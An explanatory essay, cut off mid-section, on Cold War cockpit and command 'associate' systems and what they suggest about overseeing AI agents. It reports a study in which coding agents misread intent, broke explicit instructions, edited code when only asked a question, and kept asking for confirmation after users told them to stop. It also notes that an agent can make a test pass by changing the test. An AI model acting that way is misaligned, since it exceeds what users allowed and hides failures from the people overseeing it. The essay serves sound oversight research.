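# What Cold War cockpit and command assistants teach about overseeing AI agents

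## What were the cockpit and command assistant programs?

An associate system is software that covers roughly the same range of tasks as a human crew member, may take initiative, and is subordinate to the operator. From the 1980s, the United States and several of its allies built such systems for fighter cockpits, helicopters and military headquarters. Aircraft makers, artificial intelligence researchers and specialists in human factors (the study of how people perform with machines and how to design machines for them) did much of the work. Few of the cockpit systems got past the prototype stage, but the programs and the research around them left a long record on the question of how one person can stay in charge of a machine that works faster than they can follow.

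The same question now applies to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, such as editing files or running commands. An agent may take hundreds of actions on a task while its user looks at only a handful. As in the cockpit, oversight means monitoring a system's work closely enough to notice errors and being able to stop or correct them.

### More data than a crew could use

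The programs began as a response to information overload. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, described the problem in *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan dated October of that year. The plan described combat pilots swamped by incoming data and radio traffic on which their lives depended, with dozens of switches, buttons and knobs on the control handles alone. Each component had a legitimate purpose, but engineers had become much better at adding components than at fitting the whole aircraft to one person.

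Military staffs faced a similar problem on a larger scale. Faster, longer-range weapons gave them less time to decide, while deception and camouflage made good information harder to get, so they had to weigh more options using worse evidence. Commands responded by growing into large, labor-intensive organizations.

The plan also criticized existing computers as rigid, and gave an example from a recent conflict. One side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side, which had the same type of radar, sent its aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost all four. The fix to the logic was simple, but nobody in the field could make it. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write new software and send it out to the radar sites, which took several days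 even as a crash effort.

DARPA was asking for a machine that would take chores off an overloaded crew. It was also asking for one that would cope with events its designers had not foreseen, which is much harder.

### Expert systems and Strategic Computing

DARPA put its hopes in expert systems, programs that capture how a skilled person reasons, plans or decides as a set of rules. The plan's example was finding one's way through a city with a map and landmarks. Programmers would question someone who does this well and write down the method as if-then rules. A rule for an aircraft might be "if fuel flow drops while pump pressure stays normal, suspect a stuck valve." The software checks its rules against the situation, and each conclusion may trigger further rules.

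Expert systems were attractive because they could show the reasoning behind their advice and because people could change their rules quickly. DARPA offered quick rule changes as the remedy for cases like the radar. But a typical system in 1983 held only about 2,000 rules and worked through 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA estimated that just monitoring an aircraft's power, electrical and hydraulic systems could take several thousand rules, running perhaps 100 times faster than the technology of the day allowed.

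The Strategic Computing Initiative was meant to close that gap. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces its shape to a disagreement inside DARPA. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computer designs and artificial intelligence, and let uses emerge from them. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, doubted that Congress would accept this plan and ordered a rewrite around three military applications: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force and, for the Navy, a battle management system to help commanders compare options and draw up plans. The applications were meant to "pull" the technology forward by requiring capabilities that did not yet exist.

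That origin matters when judging the outcome, because when sponsors want a project to require technology that doesn't exist yet, some of it will probably still be missing at the end, even if everyone involved does good work.

### Inside the Pilot's Associate

Early studies settled on five cooperating expert systems. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) sorts them into two assessors, two planners and an interface to the pilot. Sheila Banks was the Air Force's chief engineer on the project, and Carl Lizza was its program manager. John Retelle, DARPA's manager for the program, and Michael Kaul of the BDM Corporation gave an earlier and more vivid account in a talk to air traffic specialists in October 1985. Their talk appears in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986).

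The first assessor, system status, monitored the aircraft's condition through its internal sensors. A pilot could compare a gauge with the flight manual but had trouble spotting a slow trend that would matter later in the mission. System status was supposed to both diagnose and predict faults.

The second assessor, situation assessment, used combined data from radar and other external sensors to estimate who was nearby and what they intended. Retelle says the pilot wants a ranked list of "who is going to kill me first". Pilots call this situation awareness, a term that in human factors means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *The Pilot's Associate*, a paper on the same program, describes better situation awareness as the purpose of the whole network.

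The assessors supplied the planners with a picture of the aircraft and its surroundings. The mission planner started from the route and objectives that the crew had prepared on the ground, and revised them when conditions changed. In Retelle's example, a pilot is flying at 200 feet at night when controllers aboard a radar aircraft forbid the valley ahead and order another route. The pilot cannot work out the new plan on a kneepad in those conditions. The tactics planner handled more immediate choices: whether to attack or evade, which of two incoming missiles to avoid first, and when to begin the maneuver. These choices also affected the mission planner's work, since evading a missile can spoil the rest of the route. Retelle expected some of these tactical responses to be partly or fully automatic.

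The fifth system, the pilot-vehicle interface, connected the other four to the pilot and to the aircraft's controls. It had to prioritize competing reports. Suppose an engine is on fire, unidentified radars are sweeping the aircraft, a controller wants it somewhere else and two missiles have locked on. An expert system has an urgent report about each event. Retelle asked which report should reach the pilot first and left the answer to research, along with the question of where to keep the data that all the systems needed.

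As feared, when Lockheed's engineers combined the expert systems, each worked toward its own objective and they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, according to a Good Science Project history of DARPA's applications work in this period. Lockheed addressed this with a structure for inferring what the pilot was trying to do, so that the advice would serve one set of aims.

The designers were cautious about giving the software authority. Under the 1983 plan, the associate would do routine tasks and would start actions on its own only "when prearranged". For example, a pilot might instruct it to reset the sensitivity of the controls if the wing was damaged. This is pre-authorization, which means giving the machine permission in advance to take certain actions without asking each time. Retelle likewise told the workshop that the software would assist the pilot and not act in the pilot's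 place.

### Six minutes of computing for one of flight

In February 1986 the program chose two teams. Lockheed led eight companies and universities on a version for air-to-air combat, and McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three on a version for air-to-ground missions. Both firms agreed to pay half the cost because they expected the work to help them compete for the Air Force's next fighter. The engineers built a series of rough prototypes, with experienced flight crews advising throughout.

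Lockheed gave its first major demonstration in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The system identified and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight.

The Good Science Project does not count this slow speed as a delay. Much of the software was running on machines slower than the best available, and the planners expected parallel computers, which split a calculation among many processors, to close the gap from about 1990. Retelle's 1985 schedule had been more ambitious, with a near-real-time simulation of the whole system planned for fiscal year 1988. The result still showed that the software could produce sensible advice in scripted situations. But a missile warning is worthless if it comes six minutes late, so it was unclear whether a pilot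 could have used the advice.

For a second demonstration, in November 1989, the developers added reasoning from imperfect sensor data and moved some programs to faster languages and machines. By then the Air Force hoped to have, within three years, a version that could help fly missions. Those hopes faded around 1991. The software could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers and predict the positions that would result from them, which is much of what an adviser in air combat has to do.

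Banks and Lizza wrote that year that researchers still lacked adequate methods for reasoning under uncertainty, modeling the pilot, and developing such large systems. They also had too few techniques for verification and validation, which means showing that knowledge-based software meets its specification and does its intended job. Better hardware tends to fix slow computing, but it would not alone have provided a good model of a pilot or a way to certify thousands of interacting rules.

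The program had some success, though. Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, record that each team had completed a simulated full mission by 1991. Miller worked on most of the associate programs, so the paper is well informed but somewhat partial. Miller and Dorneich also report, citing the company ISX, that associate technology was on its way into the F-22 fighter. But the complete electronic crew member never reached an operational cockpit.

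Expert systems in general fared similarly that decade. Roland and Shiman report that Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, eventually conceded that the first generation had been narrow, brittle and isolated. DARPA had faulted the radar for the same brittleness.

### Which dates, and how much money

Accounts of the Pilot's Associate disagree about when it began. Miller and Dorneich give 1985 in one passage and, quoting Banks and Lizza, February 1986 in another. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009) dates the program from 1986 through 1992. The start dates differ mostly because the accounts count different events as the beginning. DARPA named the project in 1983, the Air Force spent 1985 and part of 1986 describing the system it wanted, and the contractors joined in February 1986. Hope of fielding the system ended in 1991, and the program closed in 1992.

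The published cost figures are harder to reconcile because they measure different things. The highest, from the online defense magazine War on the Rocks, is more than $1 billion for the whole of Strategic Computing.

| Sum | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $600 million | DARPA | Planned cost of Strategic Computing, first five years |
| Over $1 billion | War on the Rocks | Spending on Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993 |
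| $13.2 million and $8.8 million | Roland and Shiman | 1986 Pilot's Associate awards to Lockheed and McDonnell |
| About $40 million each | Miller and Dorneich | Value of the same two teams' awards |
| Nearly $80 million | Miller and Dorneich | The Army's later helicopter program |
| At least $240 million | Miller and Dorneich | More than 15 associate programs in at least five countries |

The first two rows are compatible, since one is a five-year plan and the other a ten-year total. Actual budgets ran below the plan in the early years. Roland and Shiman's figures for 1985 through 1988 add up to about $407 million, compared with the roughly $550 million implied by the plan. They note that the cuts kept several applications from getting the promised parallel computers.

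The two figures for the Pilot's Associate contracts conflict. If the 1986 awards were only the government's half, the totals come to $26.4 million for Lockheed and $17.6 million for McDonnell, still well short of $40 million each. Later phases of the work may explain the rest, but neither pair of writers breaks the sum down. The contemporary awards are the safer figure for what the government committed in 1986.

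### Successors, mostly after the Cold War

This work began during the Cold War but continued after it. When Miller and Dorneich looked back in 2006, several of the best-known associate systems dated from the 1990s or later.

The largest program was the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for two-pilot attack and scout helicopters. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes it as a five-year, $80 million research contract and the Army's largest research and development commitment at the time. It ran from 1995 to 1999 and ended with a year of flight tests in a modified Apache.

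Britain worked first on the Mission Management Aid and later on the Cognitive Cockpit, which used physiological measurements to judge the pilot's state. The American programs had mostly left out such measurements, partly because the sensors were not ready. France had the Copilote Electronique, and Germany had the cockpit assistants CASSY and, for military aircraft, CAMA. The idea also spread to oil refineries and to home care for the elderly. Miller and Dorneich count Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that offered unrequested help with letters, as the most widely deployed associate, although its developers had little contact with the military work.

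People from these programs met in Cambridge, England, in September 1994 for the third such workshop and the first in four years. The organizers attributed the gap to government reorganizations at the end of the Cold War. Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995) contains the proceedings. The aircrew present were willing to have an electronic crew member as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. The software designers reported that many of its parts existed but nobody had integrated them. Six years after Lockheed's slow demonstration, participants still doubted that an integrated version could run in real time.

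This history limits the lessons of the associate programs. Most of the systems were prototypes, and test crews used them in simulators and trial flights rather than over years of ordinary duty. Such trials can show whether the advice was good or whether pilots liked it, but not how much crews trust a system after a thousand uneventful uses or what happens to skills they stop practicing. Evidence on those questions comes largely from automation that entered service, such as airliner autopilots and flight computers.

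### Associate, autopilot and AI agent

An autopilot holds the altitude the pilot selects, even if the mission no longer calls for it. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* divides human behavior into three kinds: practiced control, following known rules, and reasoning from knowledge when no rule fits. Conventional automation handles nearly all of the first kind and part of the second, but offers only planning calculations for the third. CAMA's designers wanted software that would also infer the crew's current goals and interpret the flight situation in light of them.

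Miller and Dorneich describe the associate relationship similarly. The designers chose the word "associate" over alternatives such as "drone", "assistant" and "coach". They had in mind a highly competent machine that shared the operator's goals and had some authority to begin actions and even interrupt the operator. The operator would authorize its actions wherever feasible, either at the time or before the mission. An ordinary tool doesn't need shared goals or authorization, because it does nothing until somebody uses it.

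A present-day AI agent has comparable breadth and initiative but is built very differently. Its core is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text. The model can only produce text, so a conventional program around it, often called a harness, carries out its actions. The harness sends the model the user's goal and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to use one of them, for example to run the tests on a piece of software. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record of the task and sends the record back. If the tests fail, the model may request to open a file, then to change a line, then to run the tests again. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished, the harness reaches a limit or the user steps in.

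The harness can also hold back a request until the user consents to the action through an approval prompt. Many agents let the user approve a whole class of actions beforehand, such as any command that only reads files. DARPA's planners had proposed the same kind of arrangement for the pilot with the damaged wing.

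## How did the assistants infer what the operator wanted, and how often were they right?

An associate that takes the initiative needs some idea of what the operator wants. Pilots in combat have no time to tell a computer what they want, so the designers turned to intent inference, which means working out what the operator is trying to do from their actions and the context. Several teams got it running in simulators and in the air. It is harder to say how often the inferences were right, because the published evidence is mostly pilots' opinions.

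### Reasoning backward from the controls

While the Pilot's Associate was under way, McCoy of McDonnell Aircraft and Boys of Texas Instruments explained in *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems* how software could infer a pilot's purpose. Engineers already used models that predict a pilot's behavior by starting from a situation, working out the demands it places on the pilot, and choosing a plan and a procedure to meet them. McCoy and Boys proposed running the model in reverse. The software would start from a movement of the stick, a switch setting or even the direction of the pilot's gaze, identify the procedure it belonged to, and work back to the purpose.

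Intent is hard to infer because one action can serve many purposes. A pilot who banks hard and drops toward the ground may be evading a missile, or may just be following the planned route into a valley. In McCoy and Boys's design, the software would first check whether the action fitted a procedure it already took to be under way. A match would raise its confidence in that procedure. Otherwise, either the software had the wrong procedure or the pilot had started another one alongside it. To decide which, the software would check the stage of the mission, the known threats and the pilot's other recent tasks.

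*Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988), a technical memorandum for NASA's Ames Research Center, used probabilities to handle the same ambiguity. Its prototype tracked the likelihood of competing goals over time, given the phase of flight, the pilot's activity and what the radar had detected.

The Pilot's Associate stored the links between actions and purposes in a "plan-goal graph", which *Computer-aided fighter pilots* (Rouse, Geddes and Hammer, 1990) calls the key to the system's architecture. Goals sat at the top, the plans that could achieve them below, and the pilot's actions at the bottom. When the pilot did something, rules connected the action to a plan and the plan to a goal. The plan then became active, and the interface displayed the information needed to carry it out. A plan also became active if one of the planning systems proposed it and the pilot accepted.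 The graph let the software advise a pilot in air combat without stopping to ask questions.

A mistake low in the graph would carry through to the displays. In *Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a report for NASA, Rouse and Hammer point out that the software could activate a plan the pilot was not following, or attach the wrong information to the right plan. They also report that experts in flying first wrote down their knowledge on paper forms, which the engineers then had to rework considerably before the software performed adequately. The engineers rarely asked the experts whether the changes made sense, so the rules reflected both how pilots think and what made the software work.

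Rouse and Hammer give the example of a program that concludes from its sensors that an aircraft's landing gear has not locked. A fault in the circuit for the gear light could produce the same symptoms, but the program contains no description of that circuit, so it reaches its conclusion with full confidence. Intent inference has the same weakness, because a program cannot infer a purpose that its designers left out and may instead choose the nearest one they included.

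### Two minutes in an attack helicopter

The clearest account of how this worked in practice concerns the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, by Christopher Miller of Honeywell and Matthew Hannen of Boeing, who helped develop the Associate's interface, describes two records that all parts of the software shared. The context model held the current estimate of the state of the aircraft and the world around it. The task network held every task the crew could perform in that aircraft and alternative ways of performing it, and before takeoff it also held the plan for the mission.

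Each task in the network had conditions for starting and finishing. When a pilot's action or an event in the context model met one of these conditions, the network marked the task as active or complete. This was enough while the crew followed the plan. A third component, the crew intent estimator, handled departures from the plan by comparing the crew's behavior with it and with templates for other tasks. If the behavior fitted another task better, the estimator rewrote the network to match.

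Miller and Hannen illustrate this with a roughly two-minute scenario. A crew is flying toward an area it is supposed to scout. The displays show a wide-area map with what the crew needs for navigation, such as routes and passage points. Then the crew meets an unexpected enemy and has to respond. The Army calls this task "actions on contact", and it is not in the mission plan.

The associate could detect the change in two ways. If the sensors picked up the threat, the task network activated the new task automatically. But the sensors could be wrong, and they could not detect small-arms fire at all. When they missed a threat, the estimator had to rely on the crew's actions. If the crew flew evasively, swung the weapons around and made certain radio calls, their behavior would match the template for actions on contact, and the estimator would infer a threat.

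The interface would then change each crew member's three screens, typically to a sensor page, a tactical map and a page of flight information. The map would zoom in on the threat, drop most of the navigation symbols and show the area the enemy's weapons could reach. If the crew's behavior then suggested that they meant to fight, the estimator would activate an attack task, and a weapons page might replace the copilot's flight page. The associate would also recommend a firing position in a pop-up window, placed to avoid covering the enemy on the map.

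This method suits military flying because the Army has detailed procedures and trains its pilots to rely on them. A crew under fire therefore tends to do one of a few recognizable things.

### What eight pilots reported

In February and March 1998, Boeing tested the associate in full-mission simulations at its plant in Mesa, Arizona. Eight pilots took part in crews of two. They trained for two weeks, averaging about 14 hours in the classroom and 11 in the simulator. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four realistic missions of 60 to 90 minutes, in which people played the operations center, the artillery and the other helicopters. The crews chose their own tactics.

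The crews flew half of the scenarios and missions with the associate and half without it. They had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in both cases, and the order of the full missions varied between crews. The comparison was fair because almost any assistant would have looked good if the crews flying without it had used a cruder cockpit.

The pilots rated their workload on the Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100.

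| Workload rating (lower is lighter) | With the associate | Same equipment, no associate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46 | 57 |
| Physical demand | 40 | 54 |
| Time pressure | 46 | 62 |
| Effort | 49 | 63 |
| Frustration | 46 | 53 |

The overall difference was statistically significant even with so few pilots, and of the scores in the table, only frustration fell short of significance. Pilots also rated themselves about half a point more effective with the associate, on a five-point scale, across four kinds of mission task. However, the associate made no significant difference on the workload questionnaire's performance item.

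Before the tests, the developers decided that a display behavior would pass if its average rating was at least 3.5 out of 5. The four behaviors were choosing pages, choosing symbols, placing windows, and panning and zooming the map. Three of the four passed. Pilots reported overriding or correcting the behaviors somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then", and the choice of symbols needed the least correction. The developers' list of improvements included more predictable windows and finer control of the map.

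Pilots rated the associate's intent inference in two situations, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). They gave an average of 4.15, slightly above "frequently", for how often it activated actions on contact when it should have. They gave an average of 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it did so when they meant to continue past the threat. The developers also planned to make the software better at distinguishing actions on contact from a deliberate attack, which involves many of the same movements.

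These two numbers are the closest thing to an accuracy rate in the published ratings, but they are poor measures of accuracy. One pilot might use "frequently" to mean 70 percent of the time and another 95 percent. Pilots could rate only the errors they noticed. Sensors detecting a threat must also have triggered some of the correct activations, and those didn't require the assistant to infer what the pilot wanted.

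Miller and Hannen report other limits. The simulated version inferred intent only for actions on contact, so the simulation did not test the later step in their scenario, from evading to attacking, although the design included it. The developers also lacked the time and money to include automatic task allocation, which would have let the associate assign jobs to the pilots or to the automation. The workload savings are for the associate as a whole, including its route planners and its merging of sensor data, so the simulation cannot show how much of the benefit came from inferring the crew's intentions.

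All eight pilots left every display behavior on, although they could have switched any of them off before or during the full missions. This is better evidence than a favorable rating because it is something the pilots did, but they were taking part in a test of the equipment and may have felt they ought to use it.

Boeing was still analyzing the objective performance data when Miller and Hannen wrote. Benes and Robertson later reported on the simulation to a helicopter engineering forum in *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate Test Approach and Results for Boeing Simulation*, and Robertson reported on the flights a year later in *Flight Demonstration of an Associate System*. Boeing (1999) announced that the modified Apache had completed more than 91 successful sorties in two months at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground, and that the pilot could accept or reject any action the associate suggested. The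 sorties are good evidence that the software could run aboard a real helicopter, but they don't show how often it inferred the pilot's intent correctly, and the announcement gives no figures for that.

### Four buttons

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate showed its inferences on four small lighted buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main panel, whereas earlier associates had mostly kept theirs hidden. The buttons displayed, in a few words each, the current mission context and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate. A pilot who saw a wrong task could press its button and select another.

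Pilots rated these displays between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness, although some complained of too little training with them. Pilots also described the interface as almost always predictable. Miller and Hannen suggest that this predictability and the buttons may explain why pilots tolerated the occasional mistake.

The suggestion is plausible. If a map suddenly zooms in and loses its route markings, a pilot without the buttons has to work out whether the sensors have detected something, the display has failed or the associate has made a wrong inference. A pilot who can read "actions on contact" on a button knows why the screen changed and can correct the error. Aircrew at the 1994 workshop in Cambridge had asked for an electronic crew member that never surprised them, and an error is a smaller surprise if the pilot can recognize and undo it. But every crew that flew with the associate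 had the buttons, so the simulation could not isolate their effect.

The pilots may also have forgiven the errors because they did little harm. Automatic task allocation had been left out, so a wrong inference mostly meant the wrong page or the wrong symbols. In the full design, pilots could have authorized the associate to send a report on the enemy without the copilot's approval. False reports to headquarters would have been harder to take back than a map setting, and the pilots might have been less forgiving of them.

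### Mistake or change of plan

When a pilot does something unexpected, the software may have inferred the wrong goal, the pilot may be making a mistake, or the pilot may not have seen critical information. McCoy and Boys had noted all three possibilities, and this distinction became central to the design of the German assistants.

*Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes how CAMA, the military version, inferred what the pilot wanted. One model represented what a pilot should do, based on handbooks and air traffic regulations, and another represented the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot's behavior departed from what the models predicted, CAMA compared it with the mission objectives and flight plan goals, and classified it as either an error or intentional. CAMA responded to an error with a warning and a proposed correction, and to an intentional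 departure by revising its own plan to fit the pilot's. CASSY, the group's earlier assistant for civil flying, made the same comparison.

Suppose a pilot turns off the planned route. If the turn leads toward another aircraft, it conflicts with the objective of safety, and CAMA would issue a warning. If it leads around a storm, CAMA should replan without a warning. A warning about a deliberate turn will annoy the pilot. Treating a mistake as deliberate is worse, because CAMA will adjust the plan to fit the mistake and give no warning when one would have helped.

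Ten German Air Force transport pilots tried CAMA in a simulator in November 1997 and May 1998. Each flew a low-level mission past missile sites to a drop zone three times, coping with bad weather, other traffic and changes of destination. They rated CAMA from 1 (best) to 7 (worst) on points such as whether they always understood its actions and whether it made them aware of their own faults. Lenz and Onken report that the pilots thought it increased safety, efficiency and the chance of survival. Flight tests with experienced transport pilots followed in March 2000. As with the American helicopter, these results are judgments about usefulness and do not show how often CAMA correctly distinguished a pilot's error from an intentional action.

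In *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, Künzel and Schulte (2023) observe that assistants still often depend on a plan fixed in advance and cannot help once events make that plan obsolete. They propose inferring the pilot's intent with methods that allow for uncertainty, but their design has not yet been tested with pilots.

### How often AI agents misread their users

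An AI agent has an advantage over a cockpit associate because its user tells it in words what to do. It still misreads people, and the evidence for this comes from a much larger sample than eight pilots.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions between software developers and coding agents from September 2024 to April 2026. They looked for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A language model picked out candidate failures, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two human experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 percent genuine.

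In about 27 percent of these failures, or some 4,300, the agent misread what the developer wanted. In 44 percent of the misreadings, the developer had left out something important, and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible but wrong guess. One developer asked for pagination, meaning page-by-page navigation, and got a page that kept loading more items as the reader scrolled. Some agents also did more than they were asked because they took a question about the code as permission to change it.

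The 27 percent is a share of failures, so it gives little indication of how often a typical request goes wrong. Tang and colleagues also give failure rates per message, which allow a rough estimate. Developers had about 13 failures in total per 100 messages when using agents inside a code editor, and about 5 when using them from a command line. If 27 percent of the failures in each setting were misreadings, there were about four misreadings per 100 messages in editors and one per 100 on the command line.

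The true rates are probably higher, since the logs do not show when a developer fixes the code by hand without complaining. The counting method also changes the results greatly. *SWE-chat*, a 2026 collection of about 6,000 sessions by Joachim Baumann and colleagues, supplied part of the data. Tang and colleagues cite its finding that users pushed back against an agent's output in 41 percent of turns. The two figures may conflict less than they appear to, because a single failure can provoke several objections and the stricter study discarded nearly half of its candidates.

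People did most of the visible correcting. Only 9 percent of the failures had a resolution visible in the conversation. Of those, 91 percent were resolved after the developer objected, and the agent corrected itself in 3 percent. These figures cover every kind of failure. They somewhat understate how well agents correct themselves, because the method counts only failures that drew an objection and so largely misses mistakes that an agent notices and fixes before the developer responds.

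Failures per message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. The share caused by misread intent showed no significant trend among either editor or command-line users, which suggests that misreadings became rarer at about the same pace as failures overall. Newer agents may do better still. The developers in the study had chosen to make their logs public, so they may not be typical users.

### Whether to show the goal or ask about it

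Neither the 1998 simulation nor the study of coding sessions compared an assistant that revealed its inferred goal with one that didn't, so any judgment about the effect of revealing it has to come from the kinds of error they recorded.

Asking should help most when the request leaves something out. Such gaps account for 44 percent of the misreadings Tang and colleagues recorded, or about 12 percent of all failures. Those figures are an upper limit, because the agent has to recognize the gap before it can ask about it. An agent that goes straight to scrolling may never have considered page numbers as an alternative, just as the program with no description of the gear-light circuit had no basis for questioning its conclusion.

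Questions also take time and try people's patience. The Pilot's Associate designers had good reason to rule them out in air combat. A developer at a desk can usually spare ten seconds to answer, but one who has left an agent running overnight won't be there. Some developers in the study had told their agents to stop asking for confirmation, but the agents kept asking.

An advantage of showing the goal is that the software doesn't have to detect its own uncertainty. The helicopter's buttons displayed the inferred goal whether it was right or wrong, and the pilot had to spot the errors. An agent can do much the same by stating its interpretation of the request before it starts work. This doesn't improve the first guess, but the user can catch a wrong one before the agent spends an afternoon building on it.

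Copying the buttons would not be enough, though. Pilots and the associate shared a short list of tasks with established names, so a pilot could learn nearly everything from the label "actions on contact". Software requests have no such list. If an agent had displayed "adding pagination", it would have looked correct to the developer who ended up with endless scrolling, because the label left out the detail that the agent got wrong. The agent would have had to say that it planned to load more items as the reader scrolled. A useful display has to be detailed enough to distinguish between reasonable interpretations of a request, but the longer it gets, the less likely anyone is to read it.

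Neither remedy helps much with the most common failure in the study, breaking an explicit instruction, which accounted for 38 percent of cases, compared with 27 percent for misread intent. An agent that already has a clear instruction gains little by asking what the user meant.

On balance, an agent should state its specific interpretation before doing work that would be hard to undo, and ask when it sees two interpretations that would lead to different results. That would probably catch many misreadings early and prevent some that come from vague requests. The cockpit evidence supports this mainly by showing that pilots liked seeing the task the associate had inferred and accepted that it was sometimes wrong, though they could correct a mistake with little more than a button press.

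## How was work divided between person and machine, and which divisions held up?

An assistant that has inferred what the pilot wants still needs limits on how much of the job it may do itself. Function allocation means deciding which tasks, or parts of tasks, go to the person and which to the machine. Human factors researchers had been arguing about it for about thirty years when the associate programs began.

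### Lists, levels and stages

The debate over how to divide work between people and machines started in 1951, when a committee of the US National Research Council compared their abilities in preparation for a national air traffic control system. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the comparison, which became known as Fitts's list after the psychologist Paul Fitts. It listed machines as faster, stronger, more consistent and better at exact recall, and people as better at recognizing patterns, coping with variation, reasoning from examples and correcting errors. A designer could use the list to assign each job to whichever did it better.

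Some entries on the 1951 list are now out of date. Language models recognize patterns and handle varied input well enough that a designer who followed the list today would assign much of the work wrongly. The list also treats each job as a single unit, although most jobs have some parts that suit a machine and others that suit a person.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer division in 1978, a scale that ranked automation by how much of a task the machine does before a person must act. In the ten-level version that Cummings gives, the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterward, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

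The level of automation can be high for one part of a task and low for another. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided tasks into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Suppose someone fires a missile at a fighter. Sensors detect the launch, and software identifies the missile and estimates when it will arrive. The pilot or the machine must then choose between turning, diving and releasing decoys, and one of them must carry out the choice. A designer could fully automate the detection and analysis, leave the choice to the pilot, and have the machine release the decoys once the pilot chooses to.

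The same stages apply to a coding agent handling a failed test. The agent collects the error message and opens the relevant files, then works out why the test failed. Next it chooses between correcting the program and changing the test so that it passes. Last, it edits a file. A user can easily miss the third stage, because the test passes either way.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared ways of dividing an attack between a pilot and a computer. In the partly automated condition, the computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots in this condition responded faster on a separate monitoring task than they did under full automation, and they tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand. Controlling weapon release therefore seems to have kept them more alert while preserving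 some of the benefit of automation.

### What more automation costs when it fails

The more of a task a machine takes over, the better the person should perform when the machine works, and the worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, and a higher level or a later stage of automation counted as a higher degree.

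The correlations below run from −1 to +1. A positive number means that the measure tended to rise as automation increased.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

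The workload figure narrowly missed statistical significance, and the situation awareness figure only just reached it. The effect was much stronger in the six experiments where automation moved from analyzing information to choosing the action. There the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments had measured this. The proposed explanation is that people tend to lose track of the situation when they watch a machine choose actions instead of choosing them themselves.

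Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of the data came from students doing laboratory tasks. Four of the 18 experiments used other participants, including air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Only the one with airline pilots found the expected gain in routine performance. Of the four, only the air traffic control experiment tested performance after a failure, and it found no decline.

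The two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, then reported their own test with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They found that the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and that their handling of failures did not get worse.

Wickens and his co-authors replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The fault was in a valve in the plant, while the software that guided the crews through test procedures kept working and may well have helped them deal with the fault. The study measured awareness by asking crews how important various readings were, but the prediction is about whether operators know the current readings. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and eight crews per condition may have been too few to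 reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their skeptical conclusion.

The reply is persuasive on the main point. Someone overseeing an AI agent has to worry most about the agent's own mistakes, and the nuclear study had no equivalent of those. But the critics are right that the positive evidence is thin for experienced people doing complicated work. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, calls it an open question whether the lumberjack effect carries over to generative AI. Even the students in the older experiments had practiced one bounded task, whereas people now use language models for almost anything with no training. Designers can reasonably treat handing over the choice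 of action as the riskiest step, but they should not rely on the size of the effect.

### When automating one task changes the others

Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a more basic objection in 2002, arguing that a task cannot simply be transferred from person to machine, because automating it changes the work that remains. The person now has to set up the machine, watch it and notice when it goes wrong, and Fitts's list includes none of these tasks.

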